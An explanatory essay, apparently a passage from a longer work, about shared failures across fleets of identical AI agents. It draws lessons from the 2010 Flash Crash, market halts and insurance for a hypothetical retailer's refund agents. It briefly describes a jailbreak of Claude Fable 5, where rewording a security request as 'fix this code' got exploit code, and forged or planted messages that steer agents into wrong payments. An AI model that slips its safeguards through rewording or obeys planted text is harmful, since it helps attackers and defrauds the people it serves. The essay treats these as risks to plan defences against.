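To sell quickly at a reasonable price, the investor needs enough people who are ready to buy. Traders call this liquidity, and one way to measure it is to add up the buy orders already waiting at the exchange. Market makers provide some of it by buying from people who want to sell now and selling to others a little later for a small margin. Prices can move against them in between, so they avoid holding much. High-frequency traders do similar work much faster. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the more than 15,000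 accounts that traded E-minis from 3 to 6 May. Only 16 were high-frequency traders, but they did roughly a third of the trading.

### A program that sold 9% of the volume

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint account of the crash on 30 September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of that account's summary.

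By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index was already down about 2.5% because investors feared that Greece would not repay its debts. Waiting buy orders for E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the value of shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but others have identified it as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

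High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. That was close to the most they normally held, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. They were now competing with the program for the same buyers, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes. E-minis had become cheap compared with the shares in the index, so other traders bought E-minis and sold the shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

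With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders mostly traded with one another. In the 15 seconds before 2:45:28 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. In those 15 seconds the price fell another 1.7%, and the waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

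Meanwhile, the program sold more as trading volume rose. Part of that afternoon's volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth, so high volume was a less reliable sign than usual that there were plenty of buyers.

### Why a share of a total isn't a fixed limit

The 9% was a target rather than a ceiling, but it set the program's speed in the same way that a cap would have:

contracts to sell this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

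Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute. The program sells 900 a minute and takes about 83 minutes to sell all 75,000. If volume rises to 80,000 a minute, the program sells 7,200 a minute and finishes in less than 11 minutes. An increase of that size is realistic, since Kirilenko and colleagues report in a 2014 version of their paper that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. The rule treats 10,000 contracts that each change hands eight times the same as 80,000 contracts that investors buy to keep.

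The sale can also raise its own limit. Let *B* be the number of contracts that people trade each minute for unrelated reasons, and *s* the number the program sold in the last minute. If each contract it sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale, then:

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (*B* + *m* × *s*)

With *B* at 10,000 and *m* at 1, the program settles at selling about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, it settles at about 1,640, and if ten times, it climbs towards 9,000. Above 11.1 times (1 divided by 0.09), the program sells more every minute until it has nothing left to sell or the market stops. This threshold is like a reproduction number of 1 for an outbreak, except that here the program's selling limit is what grows.

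Real traders don't pass each contract on a fixed number of times, but the same effect appeared in the crash. Under the 9% rule, the 27,000 contracts traded in the hot-potato episode would have added about 2,400 to the program's sales, although the high-frequency traders had bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. Pete Kyle, one of the paper's authors, says in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the surge in volume made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

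The retailer could make the same mistake with its circuit breaker, which halts all refunds when an hour's payouts pass three times their usual level. Suppose the agents usually pay out $40,000 an hour, but the software takes "usual" to mean whatever they paid in the previous hour. A fraud spreads, and payouts grow two and a half times each hour:

| Hour | Payouts | Breaker that compares with the previous hour | Breaker fixed at $120,000 |
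|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | Limit is $120,000 | Does not trip |
| 2 | $250,000 | Limit is $300,000 | Trips |
| 3 | $625,000 | Limit is $750,000 | Refunds already halted |
| 4 | $1,562,500 | Limit is $1,875,000 | Refunds already halted |

With the moving limit, the agents pay out more than $2.5 million in four hours and the breaker never trips. The fixed limit stops them at about $220,000. Even at $2.5 million, every agent could be within its $500 cap, since the average is only about $250 per agent.

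An engineer can look for this problem by listing the number each limit depends on and who can change that number. If the agents or their customers can change it, the limit needs a fixed ceiling as well. The mutual fund company could have told its program to sell 9% of the volume or 500 contracts a minute, whichever was less, and the sale would then have taken at least two and a half hours. Alternatively, the limit can depend on a number that the agents can't affect. For example, the retailer might limit refunds to the value of the parcels its warehouse has scanned.

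She should also test the limits while many agents are running. In a test system, she could have a few hundred accounts repeatedly buy and return the same goods, then check whether any limit has gone up. Testing one agent at a time probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because one agent barely affects the total.

### When every firm pauses at once

The second stage of the crash began at about 2:45, in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause automatically when prices moved too far. This is sensible for one firm, because it gives staff time to check whether the prices are real. But the firms were all watching the same falling market, so many systems paused at about the same time.

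The staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. They asked whether the price data was wrong and whether their computers could handle the volume. They also worried that the exchanges might later cancel a sale but not the matching purchase, leaving the firm holding the shares. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely, while others offered to trade less or at worse prices. Some traders switched to manual trading but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

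Sell orders kept coming, many of them from ordinary investors who had left standing instructions to sell if a share fell below a certain price. Market makers had to quote prices at all times, and some did so with a "stub quote", such as an offer to buy at one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. With the real buyers gone, sell orders reached the stub quotes. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, according to figures that Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) quote in another paper called *The Flash Crash*. Buyers ran into stub quotes too, and some paid as much as $100,000 a share.

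Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of the shares traded were sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, were at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled those trades that evening. Many other trades at very low prices stood, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* points out, so an investor who had sold at half price was left with the loss.

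The regulators concluded that the market can easily do without one firm, but a crisis can develop if many leave together. Each firm had tested or at least considered how pausing would affect its own losses. The pauses became dangerous because they removed buyers while sellers kept selling.

The same could happen to a retailer that uses separate agents to check refunds for fraud. Suppose each checker pauses when it sees an unusual number of claims, and a refund agent pays the customer if it gets no objection within 30 seconds. Like a stub quote, this default seems harmless because almost no claim reaches it. If one checker pauses, the others can take over its work. But if a popular complaint on social media makes every checker pause, the refund agents pay every claim until they reach their caps, and the retailer could lose $5 million that day.

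It would be safer for the refund agents to refuse payment when the checkers don't answer, but the retailer would still have to plan for the tickets left waiting. The fleet handles 500,000 tickets a day. If the accountants can review 1,000 a day, one day without checkers would give them 500 days of work. The engineer should therefore test what the refund agents do when all the checkers are paused together. Pausing them one at a time would make the system look much more robust than it is.

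### The five-second halt

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, had a system that stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds if the next one would move the price by more than six index points. Kirilenko and colleagues explain in a 2011 version of their paper that at 2:45:28 the next trade would have moved the price by 6.5 points. During the halt, traders could still place, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and within seconds the price began to climb. By 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the fall.

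Unlike the firms' own pauses, the halt stopped buyers and sellers together. For five seconds, new buy orders could collect without sellers using them up, and the fund's program could not trade. However, the halt applied only to E-minis. Shares kept trading, and more than three minutes after E-mini trading had resumed, Accenture reached one cent. The circuit breakers meant to stop trading in the whole market never tripped, even though the main indices fell as far as 9–10% below their opening level.

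The regulators present the halt as evidence that a pause can help, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of short pauses in their 2014 version. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the halt caused the recovery. They found that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that follows the S&P 500, became increasingly delayed from about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the halt, the reports began to carry a label saying they were late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have left because they couldn't trust the prices they saw and returned once they knew which ones were old. The delay may also have been just a result of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the regulators did not think that delayed data was the main cause of the crash.

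When the retailer halts refunds, it should also check the data its agents use. A five-second pause was enough for traders whose programs could reconsider their orders almost at once. But if a false entry in the warehouse records caused the wrong refunds, the agents would make the same mistakes after a pause of any length, unless someone had corrected the entry.

### Disagreement about the cause

The regulators' explanation begins with the fund's sale in an already unsettled market. Kirilenko and colleagues agree that this sale set off the crash. They compared second-by-second changes in each group of traders' holdings with changes in the price, both during the crash and on the three days before it. They found no significant change in this relationship for the high-frequency traders while prices were falling, but it did change for the slower market makers.

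The high-frequency traders helped produce an extraordinary event by behaving as they usually did. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than about 1,500. These limits protected the firms but were tiny compared with a sale of 75,000 contracts. In the 2011 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argue that the high-frequency traders could neither have caused nor prevented the fall without trading very differently, although they made it worse when they started selling. An inspector who tested each of the traders' programs alone that morning would probably have found nothing wrong.

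This finding isn't conclusive, because the fall lasted only about 800 seconds and a change could have gone undetected in so little data. The regulators' account and the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues also aren't independent. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the paper, and some of its authors worked for the CFTC.

The program's selling speed alone can't explain the fall in price. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt, or roughly 2,600 a minute. It then sold the remaining 40,000 in less than six minutes, at about 7,000 a minute, while the price was rising. There were too few buyers before the halt but enough afterwards for a much faster sale, so the disappearance of buyers looks at least as important as the 9% rule. The rule was still a poor one, because it had no way to slow the program down when the buyers left.

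In 2015 the US government gave another explanation when it accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others without intending to carry them out. The CFTC alleged that Sarao's activity had "directly contributed" to the crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash. The orders were far from the current price, and on the days the researchers studied, large numbers of such orders had little or no effect on later prices. The researchers found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data but could not rule out that some trading program had reacted to Sarao's orders.

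Menkveld and Yueshen suggest in a third paper, *The flash crash* (2019), that part of the problem was a breakdown in trading between markets. Normally, if E-minis become too cheap, traders buy them and sell the equivalent shares, which connects sellers in one market with buyers in the other. If this stops, a large seller can rely only on the buyers in one market. Their evidence is suggestive, and their explanation and the regulators' could both be true. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", which still seems the best reading.

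### A simulated market of language models

The crash is an imperfect guide to a fleet of refund agents because its programs were not copies of one another. Kirilenko and colleagues call them "unrelated trading algorithms" in the 2014 version of their paper. Ross and colleagues cite the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules of thumb acting together. That description fits the trading firms' pauses but not the first stage, when the seller, the high-frequency traders and the traders who sold shares all followed different rules. The crash shows how limits can interact, but not what happens when thousands of traders are the same model.

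Ross and colleagues tested this in the simulated markets already mentioned. Each market had a single asset whose true value was $100. The value jumped to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66, and the simulation ended after 100 rounds. Some of the traders were copies of one language model. The others were "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold random amounts. In each round, every model saw the current price, recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and an imperfect estimate of the true value. It then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much to trade. After the orders came in, the price changed by this rule:

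new price = old price + δ × (amount bought − amount sold) / number of traders

The constant δ sets how strongly the price reacts to orders, so a high δ represents a market with little liquidity. Ross and colleagues varied the share of traders that were models and measured the tracking error, the average gap between the price and the true value.

In the first test, the models had sound information. Ross and colleagues ran each version of the market five times, with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite as the model. For all three, the tracking error fell steadily as models replaced noise traders. When every trader was a model, it averaged about $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong. Acting alike helped here because all the copies bought when the price was too low and sold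 when it was too high. In the same way, the retailer would benefit if all 10,000 of its agents refused the same forged message.

The second test used shared commentary, which was either bland or claimed that the displayed estimate of the true value was too high. Suppose the price is $100 and the estimate is $120. A trader who trusts the estimate buys, but one who believes it is 25% too high puts the true value at $96 and sells, which pushes the price further from $120.

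With the misleading commentary, the tracking error grew as models made up a larger share of the traders. The five- to sevenfold errors mentioned earlier are relative to a market of noise traders alone, so the price would have been far more accurate if everyone had traded at random. Sonnet was the only model whose orders were wrong more often than right, but only 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's orders and 54% of Haiku's were right. Some of the correct orders may have been luck, because selling was correct whenever the price was above the true value.

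Part of this result probably comes from obedience, because the commentary told the models to trade on the lower estimate. That made it more like a planted instruction than a mistaken news story, and the experiment doesn't show how much effect a wrong opinion would have had without the instruction. Every copy also read commentary from the same pool in the same round, so the test can't separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of shared reading. One way to separate them would be to give each copy different commentary and see whether the copies still made the same mistakes.

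The simulation was also small, and Ross and colleagues ran each version of the second test only three times. Three runs are enough to notice an error five times as large, but not to rank the models reliably. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did worst. This fits the researchers' claim that better models can create riskier systems, but three models are too few to establish a trend. They left the effect of larger populations for later work. Real markets also have many connected assets and traders who change their strategies, either of which could make the problem better or worse.

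All the traders in the simulation started with the same cash and holdings, so they ran out of one or the other at similar moments and then reacted in similar ways. Ross and colleagues identify this as the main reason even different models would keep acting alike in their market. The refund agents' identical $500 caps could have a similar effect if they all reset at midnight. If a fraud used up every cap by noon, the losses would stop for twelve hours, and then another $5 million would become available at once, when few of the retailer's staff are awake. If the resets were spread evenly over the day, about 417 agents would get a new $500 each hour, so the fraud could take only about $208,000 in any hour after the first wave. The daily maximum would be the same, but an accountant who noticed the problem in the second hour could still save most of that money.

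## Limiting and halting the whole fleet

Staggered resets slow a fraud, but the agents can still lose up to $5 million a day. To reduce that maximum without lowering every agent's cap, the retailer has to limit the agents' combined payouts.

### Setting a limit on the total

A fleet limit is a cap on the combined actions of all instances. Suppose the refund agents normally pay out $20 each per day, or $200,000 in all, because most tickets are questions that end without a refund. A fleet limit of $400,000 a day allows twice the normal amount and lowers the maximum daily loss from $5 million to $400,000. If the limit applies to total refunds over the preceding 24 hours, the retailer can lose at most $800,000 during a 48-hour correction lag, compared with $10 million under the $500 per-agent caps alone.

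The retailer could get the same daily maximum by cutting each agent's cap to $40, but then no agent could refund a $60 kettle. With a fleet limit, any agent can still pay $500 as long as most of the others pay much less, as they do on an ordinary day.

An engineer can choose the limit by starting from past payouts. If payouts passed $300,000 on twelve days last year and $400,000 on two, a $300,000 limit would have delayed honest refunds on twelve days and a $400,000 limit on only two. She then compares those delays with the money the limit saves. With the earlier β of 10%, an event that fools all 10,000 agents happens about once in 27 years. A $400,000 limit saves at least $4.6 million each time, an average of about $170,000 a year. If shared events fool only 1,000 agents, the limit cuts a $500,000 loss to $400,000 about once every 2.7 years, saving only about $37,000 a year. A fleet limit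 is therefore mainly protection against rare events that fool almost all the agents.

A daily limit on the fleet's total payouts does little against a patient fraudster. Someone who takes $150,000 a day brings the daily total to $350,000, which is under the limit, and has $4.5 million after a month. A second limit of $2 million over any seven days would help. Normal payouts are $1.4 million a week, so the total would reach the second limit after four days of fraud, when the fraudster had taken $600,000.

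### One counter for 10,000 agents

To enforce a fleet limit, the payment system needs a running total. It has to handle requests one at a time and add each payment to the total before sending the money. If the agents checked the total themselves, 1,000 of them could check at the same moment, after $399,500 had gone out. Each would see $500 left and pay it, and the total would go almost $500,000 over the limit. The retailer's agents handle about six tickets a second, which an ordinary database can manage.

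For a much larger fleet, or one spread over several continents, checking a single counter before every payment may be too slow. Engineers can instead hand out the allowance in blocks. Suppose ten payment servers each serve 1,000 agents. A server takes $10,000 from the central counter, approves payments from that sum without checking the counter, and requests another block when it runs low. The counter subtracts each block when it hands it over, so the total can't pass $400,000 even if messages arrive late or get lost. Money becomes available again 24 hours after a server spends it, or immediately if the server returns it unspent.

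Blocks also make a breakdown of the counter less serious. Each server normally pays out $20,000 a day, so a full block lasts about 12 hours. If the counter stops working, honest customers may not notice for some time, and a fraud can take at most the $100,000 that the servers hold between them. But one server may have to refuse a refund while the other nine have up to $90,000 left. Blocks of $1,000 would reduce that to $9,000, but each would last only about 70 minutes.

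The counter belongs on the retailer's list of shared parts, because a fault in it affects every agent. If it counts each refund twice, it halves the limit. If it leaves out refunds that agents pay as vouchers, the limit doesn't apply to vouchers. The retailer should keep the $500 caps in separate software, so that one mistake can't remove both protections.

### Honest surges and deliberate exhaustion

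Honest customers can reach the limit too. After Christmas, when people return presents, claims might come to $40,000 an hour, or $960,000 a day. The retailer can raise the limit in advance for a period like this, but fraudsters can time their claims to take advantage of the higher limit.

A product recall gives less warning. Suppose a faulty kettle brings in $600,000 of honest claims in one day, and the average refund is $40. The $400,000 limit leaves 5,000 customers waiting when the retailer needs to look trustworthy. If its accountants can review 1,000 claims a day, clearing the queue will take five days. A separate allowance for the recall, limited to one refund per serial number, would let most of these customers have their money immediately.

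An attacker can also use up the allowance on purpose. If a forged message fools 800 agents into paying $500 each, the whole $400,000 is used up, and nobody else gets a refund until the earliest payments drop out of the 24-hour count. The fraudster keeps the money, and someone who only wants to disrupt the business can repeat the attack the next day.

Dividing the allowance limits this damage. The retailer might set aside $250,000 for customers whose accounts are more than a year old, $100,000 for newer accounts and $50,000 for staff to release by hand. A fraudster who opens new accounts can then exhaust only the $100,000, although one who steals older accounts could also draw on the $250,000. The drawback is that each part runs out more often on ordinary days, because a surge of new customers can't use the money reserved for older ones.

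### Who can see the total

The retailer can count every payment its own agents make, but it can't see what other shops' agents are doing. If the same forged sentence costs 300 shops $2,000 each, every shop stays far below its limit, and nobody's accounts show the $600,000 total.

The company that provides the model is better placed to notice, since requests from all 300 shops pass through its systems. It could find the same sentence in all of them, along with the agents' instructions to pay. It generally couldn't tell whether the shops' payment systems had sent the money, so it couldn't add up the loss.

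The provider also has to keep customers' messages in order to compare them. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that this lets the company study and counter jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, but acknowledges that the policy has real downsides with customers. A shop that has promised to delete its customers' messages sooner might have to use another model.

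When anyone can download a model's weights, people can run copies on their own computers without telling the developer. Nobody knows how many are running, and the developer can't limit them together or switch them off. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it. Even where someone can see every instance, harm can be split among instances that each look harmless.

### How insurers limit accumulated losses

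Insurers use the word "accumulation" for losses from one cause that build up across many policies. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 shops a policy with a $1 million limit, and all the shops use the same model. In an ordinary year, ten shops claim the full amount and the insurer pays $10 million. If a fault in the model leads every shop to claim the full amount, the insurer owes $1 billion, even though no policy has gone over its limit.

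Kalinich told a US Senate subcommittee that traditional insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools" (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). He warned that if AI disrupted the whole economy, insurers might face total losses that they couldn't quantify. Such losses are hard to price and to pass on to reinsurers, who insure insurers.

Leung and colleagues reach a similar result when they test particular AI risks against their six conditions for insurability. The risk that a model makes things up in one company's product meets all six, but the risk of a failure at a model provider that many policyholders share does not. Losses from such a failure aren't independent, no insurer could charge a premium that covers the worst case and still find buyers, and the maximum loss has no fixed limit because the number of customers keeps growing.

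An insurer can limit its total payout for the whole event. In the example, it might pay at most $50 million for all claims that arise from one provider's error, which would give each shop five cents on the dollar. Chubb's exclusion of widespread incidents amounts to an event limit of zero. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from upstream model failures for now, because they consider this accumulation of losses uninsurable.

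Event limits need a rule for deciding which claims belong to the same event, and Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers write one into their contracts. The retailer would have the same problem with a limit on "refunds from any one fraud", because nobody knows during the fraud which refunds belong to it. A limit on all refunds doesn't require anyone to make that distinction.

The insurer also has to know how many of its customers depend on the same model. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies that weren't designed to cover them. Insurers can't total this exposure if they don't know they have it. Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers to track it across all their policies, and want the Council of Lloyd's, which oversees the London insurance market, to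 track it across that market. They also suggest that insurers work with model providers to track how much each policyholder uses AI.

An insurer's event limit applies after the shops have already lost the money and only decides who bears the loss, whereas the retailer's fleet limit stops wrong payments before they are sent. Insurance is therefore good evidence that limits on single contracts don't control a total, but it can't show how much harm a fleet limit would prevent. Moving losses back to customers also has drawbacks. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy measures to build a working market for AI insurance.

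It is hard to estimate how large an accumulated AI loss might be. Rosanes points out that the $100 billion catastrophe Trout and colleagues describe is a scenario, not a forecast. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, and some people in the industry think its commercial interest has led it to overstate the danger. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports a more cautious view from analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. They argued that AI alone doesn't create the kind of single point of failure that insurers usually worry about when they model catastrophes, though it will probably make cyber incidents more frequent and more severe.

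Claims records can't settle this yet. Leung and colleagues found that none of the AI policies they studied had a published history of losses. An insurer can still set an event limit based on how much it could afford to pay, and the retailer can do the same. If its refunds and wages come out of one account holding $2 million, the fleet limit over a full correction lag should be well below $2 million, whatever the odds of a shared fault.

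### Stock market halts after 2010

A halt goes further than a limit because it stops activity that would otherwise be allowed. Stock exchanges have more experience with halts than AI operators do. In the 2010 crash, prices recovered just after a five-second halt in one contract. US regulators and exchanges then extended the idea in two ways.

Since 2013, a large company's shares can normally trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. This rule would have stopped Accenture's fall long before its price reached one cent. Another rule halts trading in all US shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. The earlier version of this rule required a fall of at least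 10% in the Dow, so it did not halt trading in 2010.

On 24 August 2015, worries about China's economy sent US share prices down sharply at the opening and severely tested the rules for individual shares. The SEC's staff later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of what it holds. But trading in some of those shares had paused or not yet opened, so traders couldn't work out what the funds were worth or protect themselves by trading the shares. Many stopped buying. The prices of several large funds briefly fell by more than a third, while the shares they held fell much less. The S&P 500 fell by a little over 5%, which wasn't enough to trigger the market-wide halt.

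Pausing part of a fleet carries the same risk if the remaining agents depend on the paused ones. Suppose the retailer finds a fault in the German instructions and stops the 4,000 agents that use them. The English-language agents don't depend on them, so they can carry on. But if the retailer stops the agents that look up courier records for all the others, the refund agents will go on deciding claims with less information than usual. It is then safer to stop the refund agents too.

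China's stock market in January 2016 shows how halting everything can go wrong. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, both limits were reached. On 7 January the index fell 5% soon after the opening, then reached 7% within a couple of minutes of trading resuming, so the market closed after being open for only about a quarter of an hour in all. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

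Many observers blamed a "magnet effect". Once prices had fallen 5%, anyone who might need to sell that day had a reason to hurry before a 7% fall closed the market, and their selling brought the closure nearer. The two thresholds were so close that buyers had little time to appear. Other things were also pushing prices down, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the rule may have sped up a fall that would have happened anyway.

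As the Covid-19 pandemic spread in March 2020, the US market-wide halt took effect on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, then continued until the normal close. The index never reached the 13% threshold. A working group from the exchanges and the financial industry later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. But the exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts. On the first three of those days, the index closed below its level when trading halted. Still, there was no repeat of China's second closure, and the wider gap between the US thresholds seems a likely reason.

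The retailer's agents have no reason to hurry before a halt, but customers who learn that refunds stop once the fleet has paid out $400,000 will claim as early as they can, whether they are honest or fraudulent. The retailer should keep the remaining allowance private for this reason. It should also decide beforehand what staff will do during a halt, which may last much longer than one in a market. Fifteen minutes gives traders time to send new orders, but the engineers in the earlier example needed until Wednesday to repair the refund agents.

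### What stops when every copy stops

Halting all 10,000 refund agents stops refunds and also leaves customers unable to ask where their parcels are, cancel an order or correct an address. If the retailer uses the same model to check payments for fraud, halting the model stops those checks too, and any payments that staff now make by hand go out without them.

Some agents will be halfway through a task when the fleet stops. One may have cancelled an order without returning the money, and another may have returned the money without recording it. If both start again from the customer's message, the second will refund its customer twice. Each payment therefore needs a unique number that the payment system will accept only once. The retailer should also restart the agents in groups, so that thousands of them don't overload the order database. Google's servers overloaded a database this way when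 they restarted in June 2025.

What a halt stops depends on where the retailer applies it. If the retailer stops assigning new tickets, agents that are already working carry on. If it cancels the agents' login to the payment system, they can't send any more money, but they can still send emails. Shutting down the instances stops both, although emails already in the queue may still go out.

A full stop is often more than the retailer needs. The main alternatives leave different services running and different risks open:

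| Option | What customers still get | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode: agents can look things up and reply, but not pay or change anything | Answers, and a place in the queue for a refund | Agents can reveal private data or promise discounts |
| Smaller allowances: the cap falls from $500 to $20 per agent | Small refunds | Wrong payments of up to $200,000 a day |
| Fallback model: another model takes over | Nearly normal service, if that model can do the work | Any fault that both models share |
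| Full stop | A notice that the service is closed | Half-finished tasks and a growing backlog |

If a forged message causes wrong refunds, smaller allowances may be enough while engineers look for the cause, because the retailer can afford to lose some money. If a fault makes agents reveal customers' addresses, the retailer should stop the affected agents completely, because neither a payment cap nor read-only mode would stop the leak.

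Before the retailer can rely on a fallback model, an engineer has to test it on real tickets, with the same tools and instructions, and check that the supplier can handle 500,000 tickets a day at short notice. The supplier could run short of capacity if other companies have chosen the same fallback and all switch to it in the same hour.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer in response to a US government export control directive it received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026. It had released both on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

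CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order barred only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require a general public shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic could therefore comply only by cutting off everyone.

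The retailer would also have to stop all 10,000 of its agents because of a fault in 4,000 if it couldn't tell which ones use the German instructions. Before an emergency, an operator needs to label its agents by version, instructions, tools and permissions, and test that it can stop one group without stopping the others.

The reason for the order was a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model refused to review some code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". It then identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The fault was shared, since anyone could send the same words to any copy.

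Whether the jailbreak justified a halt is disputed. In its statement on the day, Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of a narrow jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all releases of new leading models. In later tests, it found that older and weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. If so, the halt did very little to limit attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, which makes the claim easier to check. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Still, a government that suspects a serious fault in such a widely used model has reason to act before it is certain, because the harm during a delay could be large.

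The halt also took the models away from people who were using them for protection. Stan reports that three days after the order, roughly 100 security professionals published a letter asking the government to reverse it. They wrote that the action had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. The signatories included executives of security companies, some of which may have lost a useful product. But the drawback they described is real. Halting every copy stops the instances that are finding weaknesses for people to repair, as well as those that attackers are misusing.

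Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers with a fallback could keep working. Notion, which makes software for notes and office work, lets customers build their own agents. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026), a copy of Notion's service log, records that custom agents set to use Fable 5 switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The disruption lasted 18 days and 19 hours, and the log classes it as minor. This suggests the switch kept the agents running, although a service log can't show whether they worked equally well. The fallback also came from the same developer, so it would not have helped if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models.

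Leung and colleagues list "a regulatory action that pulls a model from market" among the events that could affect many insurance customers at once. The version of their paper that includes this example is dated 12 June, the same day as the order. An insurer that covered business interruption from the loss of a model could have faced claims from many companies that weekend, even though the model had not broken down.

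Anthropic stopped the models all at once but brought them back in steps. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the administration lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, and access through other companies' cloud platforms was to follow as quickly as possible. For the first week, many subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

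Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that examines requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, so the fallback now applies to single requests and the rest of the fleet keeps running. This is much narrower than the halt, but the classifier took about two weeks to build. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and because it screens requests to every copy of Fable 5, those mistakes affect all of the model's users too.

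## Choosing between one model and several

A retailer can avoid depending on a single model such as Fable 5 by running two or more all the time. Computer security specialists argued about much the same choice two decades ago, when most computers ran Microsoft Windows.

### The dispute over Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) described Windows as a monoculture, a population in which most members run the same software and so share its weaknesses. Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002. Worms such as Slammer spread fast because the next computer they reached was very likely to run the same software.

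In their report, Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversity. Redundancy, such as a reactor's spare pumps, works well against random faults. But spare computers with the same weakness don't help if an attack can reach them all, so they recommended using different kinds of computer. The trade association that published the report had campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

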